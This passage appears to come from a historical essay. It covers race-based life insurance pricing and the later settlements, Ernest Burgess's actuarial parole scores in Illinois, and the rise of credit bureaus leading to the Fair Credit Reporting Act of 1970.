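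Withholding the agent's commission left the published price equal, so it complied with a law about rates. The agent lost income, which gave him a strong reason to steer the customer toward a worse policy or another insurer. State examiners later found a similar pattern in Metropolitan's larger policies. Among customers from the 1920s whose race they could determine, 82 percent of white customers had ordinary policies and 17 percent had "intermediate" ones, a class between ordinary and industrial. Among black customers, 12 percent had ordinary policies and 88 percent had intermediate ones. After sampling application files, the examiners concluded that the company had put black applicants for ordinary insurance into the intermediate class because of their race.

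Differences in mortality alone do not explain why the companies based rates on race. In Metropolitan's records for 1911 to 1916, white men aged 35 to 44 had a death rate 72 percent higher than white women of the same age, while Black men's rate was 20 percent higher than white men's. At ages 25 to 34 the race gap was larger, at 54 percent compared with 38 percent between the sexes. Yet the industrial companies charged men and women the same and did not treat white men as substandard risks, though sex-based rates became common elsewhere in life insurance. An insurer might have answered that husbands and wives usually bought cover together, so charging both the same rate drove few families away. Heen argues that the companies took white men as the norm and charged extra only where the difference matched the existing racial order.

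In 1935 New York tried to close the gap with an act that banned paying lower commissions on black customers' policies or refusing applicants solely because of their race, and set a fine of $1,000. Metropolitan then stopped soliciting black customers in the state for any kind of life insurance, and assigned collections in black neighbourhoods to employees who were not authorised to sell insurance. When a policyholder in Brooklyn complained in 1938 that he could not buy more cover from his local representative, the company replied that he was welcome to apply at a district office. Outside New York, its agents continued to earn a fifth of the normal commission on ordinary policies for black customers until at least 1949.

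Lawsuits offered little help because companies rarely gave race as their reason. One insurer refused to cover the car of Thurgood Marshall, then the lawyer for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), saying it objected to the "congested area" where he lived, Harlem. He wrote in 1940 that it was "practically impossible to work out a court case" because insurers usually refused on some technical ground.

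### What a single rate would have cost

In 1939 a committee of the state insurance commissioners' association reported that the death rate among black industrial policyholders averaged 83 percent above the white rate, and was well over twice as high between the ages of 10 and 40. Suppose that the white rate was 10 per 1,000 and the black rate 18.3, and that nine customers in ten were white. Pooling them gives a single rate of

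(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 18.3) = 10.83 per 1,000

For $1,000 of cover for one year, before running costs, the premiums compare as follows.

| | Separate rates | Single rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White customers | $10.00 | $10.83 | +8% |
| Black customers | $18.30 | $10.83 | −41% |

Each white customer would have paid 83 cents more, while each black customer had been paying an extra $8.30. The white customer's bill would have risen by less than 8 percent, because industrial policies also carried heavy charges for agents. If those charges came to $10, the bill would have risen from $20 to $20.83, or about 4 percent.

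The result depends on the racial mix of customers. With equal numbers of black and white customers, the single rate would be 14.15, and white customers would pay 41 percent more. Such an insurer had much more reason to fear losing its white customers to a competitor. This may help explain why small companies in the South, some of which sold mainly to black customers, were among the last to change.

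Falling death rates made the adjustment easier still. If both groups' rates dropped by 8 percent, the single rate would come to just under 10, and white customers would pay no more than before. Something like this happened in 1948, when Metropolitan adopted a new industrial table with lower rates than either its old standard or substandard plans, stopped issuing substandard plans and began equalizing future death benefits on existing industrial policies. It was also under pressure from a union of office workers, which had written in 1947 to the company, the NAACP and insurance commissioners around the country, reporting that black applicants could sometimes get only substandard policies and that agents earned less for serving them.

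A single rate protects people only if the insurer has to accept them, as a case from Wisconsin shows. The state ran its own life insurance fund, which by law charged standard premiums to everyone except people in hazardous jobs. The insurance commissioner classed all non-white applicants as substandard risks and, since he could not charge them more, refused them all. In 1949 he rejected James Rancher, a student who had applied for $1,000 of cover. A trial court upheld the rejection, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 1953. It found evidence that some black applicants, properly screened, would live as long as white ones, and held that the commissioner had not shown that sorting by race was the only way to serve the fund's purposes. The court was interpreting the fund's own statute, so its ruling did not bind private insurers.

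The industry's common table followed in 1961. Its makers took the basic data from white men and women insured by eighteen companies between 1954 and 1958, although writers often call the table "race-merged". They added margins to allow for differences between companies, including the racial mix of their customers. Companies used the table to calculate reserves and could still set their own prices. The committee assumed that an insurer with substandard plans could ask its state for permission to use another table. Even so, the new table gave every company the same official starting point and did away with the separate substandard table of 1941.

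The large insurers kept some of their older practices. Metropolitan ended its race-based commissions by 1958, but until at least the mid-1960s it kept recording applicants' race and setting different policy limits and examination requirements for black applicants. It also used occupation as a proxy for race. Gale and colleagues describe a list of supposedly dangerous occupations that included bellhops, porters and hotel housekeepers, jobs that black workers mostly held. The company rated hospital kitchen workers as higher risks than nurses on tuberculosis wards.

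### Old policies and the settlements

A life policy can run for decades, so a company that dropped race-based rates for new customers could still be collecting them from old ones. In 1988 the commissioners' association surveyed life insurers, and 52 of the 2,753 companies that responded said they had at some time charged race-based premiums. Most of the 52 had stopped selling such policies by 1964 or 1965, and all but one had stopped by 1987. But 22 were still collecting race-based premiums on policies already sold.

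The count was almost certainly too low as a measure of past practice. The companies reported on themselves, and the survey covered premiums, which left out the Hancock's method of paying no commission. Takeovers also obscured past practice. A lawsuit in Louisiana concerned policies that nearly 300 companies had sold over five or six decades, all of which were by then held by three insurers. The plaintiffs estimated that more than 4.5 million of the policies were still in force, while the insurers' expert estimated slightly more than one million.

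State insurance departments went further in 2000, using their power, acquired in the previous century, to demand records. Florida's commissioner ordered American General to stop collecting inflated premiums on old policies. In June New York told every licensed life insurer to search its files and report by mid-August. It asked for rate charts, mortality tables, agents' contracts, commission schedules, underwriting manuals and board minutes. These documents could reveal unequal treatment even where prices were equal, and New York's department used such records in its 2002 examination of Metropolitan to reconstruct the practices of the 1920s and 1930s.

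American General settled within two months of Florida's order. Gale and colleagues list the main lawsuits that followed, and their outcomes.

| Insurer | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| American General | 2000 | Settled, $206 million |
| Liberty National | 2001 | Dismissed |
| Mutual Savings | 2002 | Settled, $11.6 million |
| Prudential | 2002 | Settled, $1.2 million |
| Metropolitan | 2002–03 | Settled, $160 million |
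| Pellerin | 2005 | Judgment for the insurer |
| Jefferson-Pilot | 2006 | Court refused a class action |
| John Hancock | 2009 | Settled, $24.4 million |

The five settlements totaled about $403 million. The largest covered 9.1 million black policyholders and averaged about $23 each. Prudential donated most of its settlement money to the NAACP's legal fund and the United Negro College Fund, and only $200,000 went to policyholders. The Jefferson-Pilot suit failed as a class action partly because some policyholders had waited too long to sue.

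None of these settlements established that the rates had been illegal. The plaintiffs relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives all citizens the same right to make contracts and prohibits intentional race discrimination in them. In Pellerin, the only reported case in which a court decided whether race-based rates violated the act, the judge held that premiums based on sound mortality data did not. In 2005, an insurer that charged black customers more could therefore still use accuracy as a defence, except in states with their own bans.

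### Why practice changed

Heen argues that race-based rates ended mainly because ideas about race changed, and that the bans did little. During and after the Second World War, scientists publicly rejected the theory that races differ in inborn vitality, and a 1950 UNESCO statement declared race to be largely a social myth. It became much harder to justify charging black Americans more if they died younger because of how the country treated them. Civil rights groups pressed this argument, falling death rates made equal rates less expensive for insurers, and rising incomes made black families attractive customers. Metropolitan equalized its industrial rates in 1948 and the industry had its common table by 1961, both before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Heen calls the later litigation a "mop-up".

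In 2012 only 17 states prohibited insurers from using race to set life insurance rates, and Louisiana expressly permitted it. Gale and colleagues nevertheless know of no American life insurer that openly uses race to set rates today, so legal bans cannot be the only reason companies refrain.

They also used 2014 survey data on about 21,000 black and white adults aged 25 to 64 to test whether the bans affect who has life insurance now. Black adults were 10.8 percentage points less likely than white adults to have a policy. After the researchers adjusted for income, wealth, age, education, family and similar differences, black adults were 3.75 points more likely to have one. If the state laws still mattered, the black coverage rate should have been relatively higher in the strict states. The difference was 0.4 of a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Coverage for everyone was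 3.4 points lower in those states, but the effect shrank to 1.4 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how strictly each state regulated discrimination in other kinds of insurance.

These results have limits. Black adults live shorter lives on average, so a policy priced without regard to race is a better bargain for them, and they should be somewhat more likely to buy one. Nobody has shown that 3.75 points is as large a difference as fair treatment would produce. The researchers distrusted the survey's data on the value of policies, so they compared only whether people had a policy, not its size. Older research reviewed by Gale and colleagues found that black families tended to hold smaller policies. A comparison of states in 2014 also can't show what the laws did in 1890, when insurers openly used race in states without such laws.

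The evidence from that period is against the bans. They gave a black customer in Boston or New York the same printed price as a white one, which black customers in most of the country did not get until the 1950s or later. But the Prudential responded by giving up black customers across the country, the Hancock sold them almost nothing, and Metropolitan cut agents' pay for selling to them instead of charging them a higher premium. Legislators could have added a duty to serve, as the Wisconsin court in effect did for the state fund, but a company could have complied and still told its agents which streets to skip. The certificate was even weaker, since it helped only applicants who had already reached an examination.

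Heen's account fits new policies better than old ones. In 2000, half a century after the change in ideas, several insurers were still collecting premiums at rates they had stopped offering new customers decades earlier. Metropolitan had raised the benefits on its existing industrial policies in 1948, so the others could have done the same. Some insurers adjusted their old policies voluntarily after the 1988 survey, but American General kept collecting premiums at the old rates until a regulator ordered it to stop.

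## Parole prediction in Illinois, 1923–1960s

In 1933 Illinois began using the parole violation rates of groups to help decide how long people stayed in prison, much as insurers used the death rates of groups to set prices. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, developed the method after a corruption scandal in the state's parole system.

### Sentences without a fixed end

Under an indeterminate sentence, the judge sets a maximum term and a parole board decides how much of it the prisoner serves. A man sentenced to one to ten years might leave after one year or stay for all ten. Parole is supervised release before the term ends, and the authorities can return a parolee to prison for misconduct. Stevenson and Cox (2026) explain in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that the seriousness of the crime had little to do with the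 time served. Boards were supposed to judge what type of person the prisoner was and whether he had reformed, so someone they thought beyond reform could serve decades for a minor offence.

In 1923 Sam Warner compared the files of 300 men who had kept their parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with those of 300 who had violated it. He concluded that almost nothing in the files, apart from the psychiatrist's report, would help a board decide whom to parole. The sociologist Hornell Hart disagreed, in a reply that Vold (1931) recounts in *Prediction Methods and Parole*. Four percent of the violators, and none of the successes, had said that their mothers had been arrested or jailed. If violators were no more likely than successes to say this, the chance that all 12 or so of these men would be violators was less than one in 4,000. Hart proposed adding up many weak signs like this into a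 single score, which he thought could halve the violation rate.

Three years later, prisoners armed with scissors killed a deputy warden during an escape in Illinois. The police searched his office and found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. Some people called for parole to be abolished, and the governor appointed a commission of independent experts to save it. Burgess, a member of the commission, had so little training in statistics that he sat in on a colleague's course in 1927.

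### One point for each favourable trait

For the commission's 1928 report, Burgess sorted the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons, by 21 factors such as offence, age and marital status, and compared violation rates within each factor. At Joliet prison, 28.4 percent of all parolees had violated. The rate was 44.4 percent for men with no work record, 30.3 percent for casual workers, 24.3 percent for irregular workers and 12.2 percent for regular workers. A man earned a point on each factor where his category had a lower rate than the whole prison, so only regular and irregular workers earned a point for their work record. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler 1955) reprints the resulting experience table for Joliet. In Illinois practice, a major violation was a new crime and a minor one was a breach of the parole rules (Ohlin 1951, *Selection for Parole*).

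| Points | Men | Minor violation | Major violation | Any violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | – | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 13.6% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3% | 14.8% | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4% | 43.7% | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

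*Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) lists being married, having no earlier convictions and keeping the prison rules as signs of a good risk, so a hypothetical prisoner with all three gets three points. His irregular work record earns him a fourth. If seven of the other 17 factors also favour him, he has 11 points, which puts him in a group where 22.7 percent violated parole. If the clerk had recorded him as a casual worker instead, he would have ten points and be in a group where 34.1 percent did.

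The violation rates run from 1.5 to 76 percent, but most men had middling scores, which were little help in predicting whether they would violate parole. A prediction that all 1,000 men would succeed would have been wrong about 285 of them. Predicting failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer would have been right about 76 and wrong about 34, and would have missed the other 209 violators. That makes 243 mistakes, or 15 percent fewer. In 1949 Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Duncan made this kind of comparison for 22 published tables, and Schuessler reports that the average reduction in mistakes was 16 percent. Burgess's figures also overstate his method's accuracy, because he calculated them from the same men he had used to build the table.

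### Race, "social type" and neighbourhood

Several of the 21 factors now look indefensible, including race or nationality and "social type", which sorted prisoners into groups such as hobo, ne'er-do-well, "mean citizen", gangster, recent immigrant and farm boy. Vold objected that one man could be several of these at once. To test how consistently a similar scheme could be applied to Minnesota records, he classified 198 cases a second time and had another investigator classify some of them. Social type was the least consistent of his categories.

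According to Stevenson and Cox, Benjamin Wiggins found that two of the nine neighbourhood categories in Burgess's private notes were "negro neighborhoods" and "negro rooming house neighborhoods", though neighbourhood looks more neutral in the published list. Race could therefore affect a score twice, directly and through neighbourhood. In 1931 Burgess's research assistant, Clark Tibbitts, built a table for the Pontiac reformatory that marked prisoners down for being black and also for coming from or returning to a black neighbourhood. On the Joliet table, dropping from 12 points to 10 raised a man's predicted chance of violating parole from 15.1 to 34.1 percent.

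### Weights, luck and stale tables

Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck of Harvard published a rival method in 1930. They had traced more than 90 percent of 510 men whose parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory had ended in 1921–22. Their table for parole boards used seven factors, mostly about crime, work and conduct in the reformatory, and left out race. They scored each man by adding up the failure rates of the categories he belonged to, instead of giving points. Among men with the lowest totals, 7.1 percent were complete failures, compared with 82.8 percent of those with the highest.

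The Gluecks objected that Burgess treated strong and weak signs alike. Vold gives an example from the Minnesota state prison, where 24.7 percent of all parolees violated parole. The rate was 24.9 percent for men who had only been arrested, fined or put on probation before, and 51.4 percent for men who had served one long and one short term. Burgess's method gives men in both groups zero points, while the Gluecks' method adds 24.9 to the total for a man in the first group and 51.4 for a man in the second.

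In practice this made little difference. Vold scored 597 Minnesota parolees both ways, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92. Later researchers did slightly better with statistically fitted weights, but one such table, for 455 federal parolees, made only about 10 percent fewer mistakes than predicting the same outcome for everyone. The fitted weights for the Phoenix youths brought similarly little improvement. When a score adds up many overlapping items, a man who does badly on the heavily weighted ones usually does badly on the others too.

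The choice of outcome made more difference. Burgess counted violations that officials had recorded during parole. The Gluecks followed men for five years after parole, and some of the men admitted crimes that the police had never detected. By that measure, 63.3 percent were complete failures, more than twice the violation rate at Joliet.

A harder problem was that part of a table's success could be luck. If a researcher awards points to whichever categories happened to do well in one set of records, high scorers will have done well in those same records. Statisticians call the loss of this lucky part in new cases shrinkage. In one experiment, Vold built a table from the 17 factors with the weakest links to parole outcomes, including height and weight. Among 542 state prisoners, violation rates still ranged from 2.8 percent at the top of the table to 56.1 percent at the bottom. But when he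 divided the men at random into two halves, the violation rate for those with seven points was 32.6 percent in one half and 13.7 percent in the other.

His main table held up better. Its lowest scorers violated at rates of 52.4 and 66.0 percent in the two halves, and in each of the other bands the two halves' rates were within four points of each other. But the test was weak, because he had picked the factors using all the cases. Barkev Sanders ran a stricter test in 1935. He built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and applied it to 2,838 released in the next six months. The violation rates progressed steadily across the table in the first group but erratically in the second.

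Tables also went out of date. Michael Hakeem compared the violations of 1,108 Illinois parolees of 1939 and 1940 with the rates in the state's 1938 table. Schuessler reports that the actual rates were consistently lower, by about 13 percent on average. Ohlin found the same with 8,013 parolees from 1936 to 1944. His solution was to forecast a new group's five-year violation rate from its first year on parole, since first-year violations were a steady share of the five-year total. If half of all violators had usually failed in the first year, and 10 percent of a new group did so, he could forecast 20 percent for that group.

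### The prison actuaries

Starting in 1933, Illinois placed a "sociologist-actuary" in each of its main prisons. Ferris Laune was the first, and several of his successors were Burgess's former students. Whenever a prisoner came up for parole, the actuary sent the board the violation rate for the prisoner's group. Board members also had a psychiatrist's report, the prisoner's criminal history and his plans for a job and home, and they heard from him in person. Burgess warned them against using the rate mechanically.

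He announced encouraging results in 1936. At one prison, more than 1,000 men paroled under the new board had violated 24.4 percent less often than the table predicted. At another, violations were 40 percent below the prediction, or 18.8 percent once he allowed for the board's choice of better risks. For every 100 violations the table predicted, that allowance lowered the expected number to about 74, and the actual number was 60. The board was clearly favouring low-risk men, but it might have done so without a score. Burgess himself remarked that the statistics nearly always supported common sense, and any board would notice a long criminal record.

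The rest of the drop is also unclear evidence. Burgess credited careful selection, better supervision and a more efficient criminal justice system, but he had no comparison group. A large drop below the prediction also means that the table was overstating the risk, as Hakeem and Ohlin later found.

Parole officers also received the predictions, so a score could affect the outcome it was meant to forecast. A man counted as a violator if officials issued a warrant for his return, and Ohlin notes that officers often overlooked minor breaches by men who seemed likely to settle down. An officer who read that a man had an 85 percent chance of failing might be less patient with him, or work harder to keep him out of trouble. No study separated these effects or established how many decisions the scores changed.

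### The eugenics argument

Stevenson and Cox argue that parole scores grew out of eugenic criminology, the theory that most crime comes from an innately inferior class of people. Its followers wanted to lock such people up indefinitely, partly to stop them having children. The Gluecks fit this account well. They wanted psychiatrists and other medical experts to take over sentencing, with power to hold dangerous people for life, and they recommended sterilizing some delinquent women.

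Burgess's link to eugenics is harder to judge. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and a textbook he co-wrote reprinted a eugenicist's advice to stop "the feeble-minded, drunkards, paupers" and others from marrying their like. But he was best known for attributing crime to poverty and the disorder of changing city districts, and he wrote little about biology. Stevenson and Cox concede that his membership made him "simply a man of his time".

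Their better evidence is the design of the score. Of Burgess's 21 factors, only a man's punishment record in prison could be read as a measure of reform. Almost everything else dated from around his sentencing, so the score could hardly change no matter how much he changed. That makes sense if Burgess was ranking fixed types of people. But the first researchers may simply have used whatever information was on hand, as critics complained at the time. Laune, also a member of the society, argued that a score should measure a prisoner's changing attitudes, so eugenic beliefs did not always lead to a fixed score.

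Bernard Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2006) traces the scores to a different source, the early twentieth century's effort to fit punishment to the individual. The two accounts are compatible, because a board that has to judge individuals needs some theory of how they differ, and eugenics offered one. Stevenson and Cox reject the idea that a practice is wrong because of where it came from, and they accept that a score may do no worse than a judge's intuition. They object to present use because it confines people for crimes they have not committed, and this objection does not depend on whether eugenics influenced Burgess.

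### A score the prisoner could not contest

Burgess's commission had recommended that the state publish parole statistics every year, after an audit by an expert or a competent committee. Burgess was still arguing for this in 1936, hoping to win over newspapers that reported parolees' crimes and ignored their successes. The statistics might have reassured the public, but a prisoner could not have learned anything about his own case from them.

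Prisoners had no right to see or dispute their scores. Parole laws in many states gave boards wide discretion, and a national conference endorsed this in 1939. The score was only advice, so the board could refuse a man with a good one, and he could not tell whether the score had affected the decision. Ohlin quotes prisoners' explanations for refusals, which included newspaper campaigns, a prosecutor's grudge and a victim's father. One man supposed the board must "throw the sheets in front of a fan". None of the prisoners he quotes mentioned a score. Ohlin thought the authorities had perhaps done too little to communicate with prisoners.

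Seeing his file would have helped a prisoner mainly by letting him challenge mistakes, such as a clerk wrongly calling him a hobo or a casual worker. On the Joliet table, one such entry could add 11 points to his predicted percentage. Like the youths in Phoenix, he could have done little else to change his score. Even so, Illinois gave prisoners less than the weak certificate that Massachusetts had offered since 1884 to black applicants refused insurance.

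Nobody with influence had much reason to demand a remedy. Newspapers wanted fewer releases, and sociologists, who wanted accurate predictions, argued far more over the number of factors and their weights than over what to do with a man who scored badly. The worst mistakes were also missing from the records, because the tables counted parolees who committed crimes but left out men who would have kept their parole and never got it. In the Minnesota institutions that Vold studied, parolees amounted to only about a third of admissions, so his tables described people whom a board had already selected.

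Only the sociologists' own research checked the scores, and it had no legal force. Hakeem's findings showed that the 1938 table was out of date, but he published them ten years after the table appeared. By 1951 Ohlin had reduced the 21 factors to 12 with no loss of accuracy and built a new table from men paroled between 1940 and 1945. The old method stayed in use at Pontiac into the 1950s. The research could test whether a score predicted violations, but it gave a prisoner no way to challenge the entries behind his own score.

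Illinois was the only state to use such a score until the 1960s, and the federal parole system adopted Burgess's one-point method in the 1970s. As late as 2017, when most states still left release dates to parole boards, *The Future of Parole in America* proposed that prisoners be able to review and challenge their risk scores.

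## Credit bureaus and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970

Until April 1971, most Americans generally could not see or dispute the files that lenders, insurers and employers bought about them, much as an Illinois prisoner could not see or dispute the entries behind his parole score. The firms that sold these files began by reporting on merchants, and American courts had shielded them as long as they kept their reports confidential. In the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, Congress gave people a way to see and challenge their files. In return, it protected the firms from most lawsuits over what people found there.

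### Tappan's book

In the 1840s, a New York wholesaler selling goods on credit to an Ohio shopkeeper needed to know whether the shopkeeper would pay. Bunk's *Rate the Room* recounts how Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant and abolitionist whose business had failed in the panic of 1837, began selling that information in 1841. Correspondents around the country reported on local traders to his Mercantile Agency, later called R. G. Dun. His clerks kept the reports in books, and subscribers could ask about a customer.

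In July 1848 the agency recorded that H. Beardsley & Co., a shop in Norwalk, Ohio, had been sued. According to the report, John Beardsley's wife was also about to sue him for divorce, he had put his property out of his hands, and the store would probably close if she did. On a visit to New York, Beardsley traced the story to Tappan's books. Tappan promised to check it, went back to the same informant, and kept the entry when the informant confirmed it. Beardsley and his partner sued for libel.

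Under libel law, a person who repeated a damaging statement about someone's business normally had to prove it was true or pay damages. Privileged communications were an exception. If a person had good reason to speak and replied in good faith to someone with an interest in knowing, the victim could win only by proving malice. The usual example was an employer who gave a former servant a bad reference.

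In *Beardsley et al. v. Tappan*, tried in federal court in New York in 1851, Judge Betts told the jury that Tappan could have claimed this protection if he had spoken privately to a merchant who asked. But Tappan had put the report in a book that his clerks could read, and the judge regarded the clerks as outsiders. Betts added that keeping the entry after learning it was false would be evidence of malice. The jury awarded $10,000. In an 1867 opinion, Justice Nelson denied Tappan's request for a new trial. He feared that legalizing such agencies would place country merchants under "an organized system of espionage and inquisition", though he conceded that forbidding them might stop sellers from making reasonable inquiries.

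Tappan finally won a new trial in 1871, on a different point. The jury had heard the whole record of the divorce case, including Beardsley's allegation that Tappan's own informant had arranged the suit to make the report come true. The lawyer who filed the suit admitted that he could not say he had ever spoken to Mrs. Beardsley. In *Tappan v. Beardsley*, Justice Miller of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the jury should not have heard this material and that it must have increased the damages. He did not rule on privilege. The agency guarded its sources closely. According to the Court's account of the trial, one of Tappan's clerks refused to name the correspondent in Norwalk, and the judge jailed him for contempt.

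### How the courts rewarded secrecy

By then New York's highest court had taken a friendlier view. In *Ormsby v. Douglass* (1868), a subscriber who held a promissory note endorsed by Waterman Ormsby asked Benjamin Douglass, Tappan's successor, about Ormsby. Douglass accused Ormsby of a crime but refused to put the accusation in writing. The court treated that refusal as a sign of good faith and ruled against Ormsby. It did not matter that Douglass sold such information for a living, because a merchant could lawfully pay an agent to make inquiries, and several merchants could share one.

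The same court ruled against Bradstreet, Dun's main rival, three years later. Bradstreet printed its ratings twice a year, with weekly corrections, and sent about 10,000 copies to merchants and bankers around the country. In *Sunderlin v. Bradstreet* (1871), the judges found that few if any of those readers had dealings with the firm that was suing, so Bradstreet had no good reason to tell them about it. Printing the ratings in a number code did not protect Bradstreet, because every subscriber had the key.

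Federal judges soon adopted the distinction between private answers and general publication. A court in Arkansas protected good-faith answers to interested subscribers in *Erber & Stickler v. R. G. Dun & Co.* (1882). In *Trussell v. Scarlett*, decided in Maryland the same year, Dun's Baltimore office had told a wholesaler that C. W. Trussell, a West Virginia merchant, had assigned his property to his creditors. Trussell sued for $10,000 but conceded he could not show bad faith. The judge held that the report was privileged even if false and refused to let the jury see it. Trussell then dropped the case. In a note printed with the decision, the legal scholar Francis Wharton ranked the agencies next to railroads and telegraphs in their usefulness to trade. He thought they would soon disappear if they had to publish what they collected.

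This rule benefited the people described in the reports by limiting the spread of gossip. But it also made a report safest for the agency when its subject never heard about it. If Judge Betts was right that keeping an entry after a complaint could prove malice, an agency that invited complaints was creating evidence against itself. No court required an agency to check its reports with the people they described.

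### Files on ordinary people

Similar firms grew up to report on shoppers. *The Credit Rating Book for Cleveland* of 1909, which Financial History (2017) reproduces, rated John D. Rockefeller and his family along with other residents. Lauer's *The Good Consumer* traces the business from the merchants' agencies to the professional credit bureaus of the early twentieth century. A bureau was typically a local office with a drawer of index cards, which it updated irregularly and often kept indefinitely.

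Consumer debt grew from less than $6 billion in 1945 to more than $116 billion in 1969, and credit bureaus' files grew with it. By the late 1960s the bureaus held records on more than 110 million people, and in 1967 they issued over 97 million reports. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 1971 note in the Duke Law Journal, cites a Senate report for these figures. An ordinary file showed a person's debts and how promptly they paid, along with court judgments and other public records.

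Other firms sent investigators to ask about people's private lives. The largest was the Retail Credit Company of Atlanta, founded in 1899, which worked mainly for insurers. Its staff interviewed neighbours and acquaintances about an applicant's drinking, morals and health. Beattie's *U.S. moves to curb prying* (1971), a newspaper report, put the company's files at 45 million. It cited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who said an average report took 40 minutes, including travel and typing. The company also tracked how often each investigator recommended a refusal, and at one time set targets of 8 percent for life insurance and 10 percent for driving records.

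Court records from the 1970s suggest that the 40 minutes may have been an overestimate. The company sold more than 20 million reports a year and had about 4,600 salaried investigators. If they did all the work, each completed about 17 reports per working day, or one every 28 minutes. The time per interview could have been longer if some reports needed little new inquiry or came from people outside the salaried staff.

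Beattie describes two women who needed life insurance to complete a business deal. Retail Credit told the insurer of "severe criticism of the morals of both women" and alleged lesbian activity. Its sources were neighbours, none of whom claimed to have seen anything. The insurer refused the policy, and the women had no way of finding out why.

Meanwhile, strangers could easily buy a report. In 1969 CBS News set up a company that consisted of a rented mailbox and a letterhead. It asked 20 credit bureaus for reports on people whose names it had picked at random from telephone books, saying that it wanted to offer them credit. Ten sent reports without asking questions. In the broadcast that March, CBS cut between this experiment and the head of the bureaus' trade association saying that only legitimate lenders could get a report.

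### The computer scare

Congress came to the subject by accident in 1966, when a committee investigated a plan to let federal agencies, including the tax authorities and the Census Bureau, share statistics through a single database. According to Lauer's *Database Panic*, the hearings ended the plan but alerted politicians to the private files that already existed. The first computerized credit bureau, Credit Data Corporation, had opened in Los Angeles a year earlier, and its rivals were rushing to computerize too.

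Alan Westin, a professor at Columbia University, became the best-known critic. He argued in March 1970 that computerizing paper files threatened civil liberties by making them so easy to access. People would find it harder to escape old mistakes by moving to another town, according to Garfinkel's *Separating Equifax from Fiction* (1995), which recounts his campaign. Westin wanted people to have a legal right to inspect and contest their files, and a public agency to review how the data banks operated and hear appeals.

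Yet most of the abuses that shocked Congress had taken place on paper. Retail Credit had not yet computerized its files when Westin attacked it, and the CBS experiment had needed only a letter. Computers made the old faults more serious, since a false entry could reach more lenders and follow a person further. They also drew attention to an industry that few people had noticed before.

House and Senate committees held at least four sets of hearings on credit reporting between 1968 and 1970. The Senate banking committee concluded that people often did not know a report had hurt them, could not see the file if they found out, and struggled to correct it. It also objected to careless handling of private information, intrusive gossip, outdated court records, and how hard it was to live down a bad report even after years of good conduct. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who led the effort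 for a law, admitted that nobody had made a definitive study of how accurate the files were. But he told the Senate in 1969 that even if they were 99 percent accurate, the errors would harm more than a million people.

### Proxmire's bargain

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in October 1970 as a late addition to a bill about bank records and secret foreign accounts, which annoyed some House members. The act set rules for the bureaus and for the companies that bought their reports (U.S. Congress, 1970), and these rules would have changed the case of the two women.

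The insurer would have had to tell them that a report had contributed to its refusal, and give them the name and address of the firm that wrote it. This early form of adverse action notice also applied to refusals of credit or jobs and to higher charges for credit or insurance. Proxmire told the Senate that people would learn the reasons for a refusal, but the notice only had to name the bureau. Congress did not require lenders to give specific reasons until 1976.

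The women could then have gone to Retail Credit, which would have had to tell them the "nature and substance" of everything in their files except medical information. This would have been free if they asked within 30 days of the notice. They could have brought one companion and asked a trained employee to explain the file, but they had no right to handle it or take a copy. The company would also have had to say who had received reports on them over the previous six months, or two years if the reports were for employers.

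If they disputed the story, Retail Credit would have had to investigate again within a reasonable time and delete anything false or no longer verifiable. This was the strongest part of the Act because it put the burden of proof on the company. It worked best for facts that left a record, such as an unpaid bill. For gossip, as Beattie pointed out, the investigator would probably go back to the same neighbours. The women would not learn the neighbours' names unless they took the company to court. If the neighbours stood by their story, the women could add a statement, which the company could limit to 100 words if it helped them write it.

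Other rules applied whether or not anyone complained. Bureaus could sell reports only for listed purposes, such as credit, insurance and employment, though the last of these was any "legitimate business need". They had to drop most bad information after seven years and bankruptcies after 14. The time limits did not apply to reports for loans or life insurance policies of $50,000 or more, or for jobs paying $20,000 or more, so an old mistake could still count against someone when the stakes were high. A firm preparing a new investigative report could reuse gossip from an earlier one only if it had verified the gossip again or received it within the previous three months.

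In exchange, people lost the right to sue bureaus, their customers or their informants for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over anything they learned through these disclosures, unless somebody had supplied false information with malice or intent to injure. Most people lost less than it appears, because judges had been demanding proof of malice for decades and few people had ever seen a report to sue over.

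The Act also created a new kind of claim by requiring bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A person harmed by a careless breach could recover their losses and legal costs, and punitive damages were available if the breach was deliberate. Victims no longer had to prove malice, but they did have to show what was wrong with the bureau's methods, which only the bureau knew well. Lenders and neighbours who supplied information had no matching duty, so a lender's honest mistake might leave the victim with nobody to sue.

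Enforcement fell mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices unfair business practices. Representative Leonor Sullivan's rival House bill would have required detailed regulations (Federal Reserve, 1970). Congress left these out, and it rejected further attempts to give the FTC rule-making power in 1973 and 1976. It also did not create the reviewing agency that Westin had wanted. The FTC had to establish what "reasonable procedures" meant by suing one company at a time.

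### The Retail Credit case

The most important of these suits began in February 1974, after an investigation of more than two years. The FTC accused Retail Credit, which soon changed its name to Equifax, of several violations, including selling reports to customers without a permitted purpose and reporting information that was too old. The longest dispute was over whether the company had pushed its staff to find unfavorable information.

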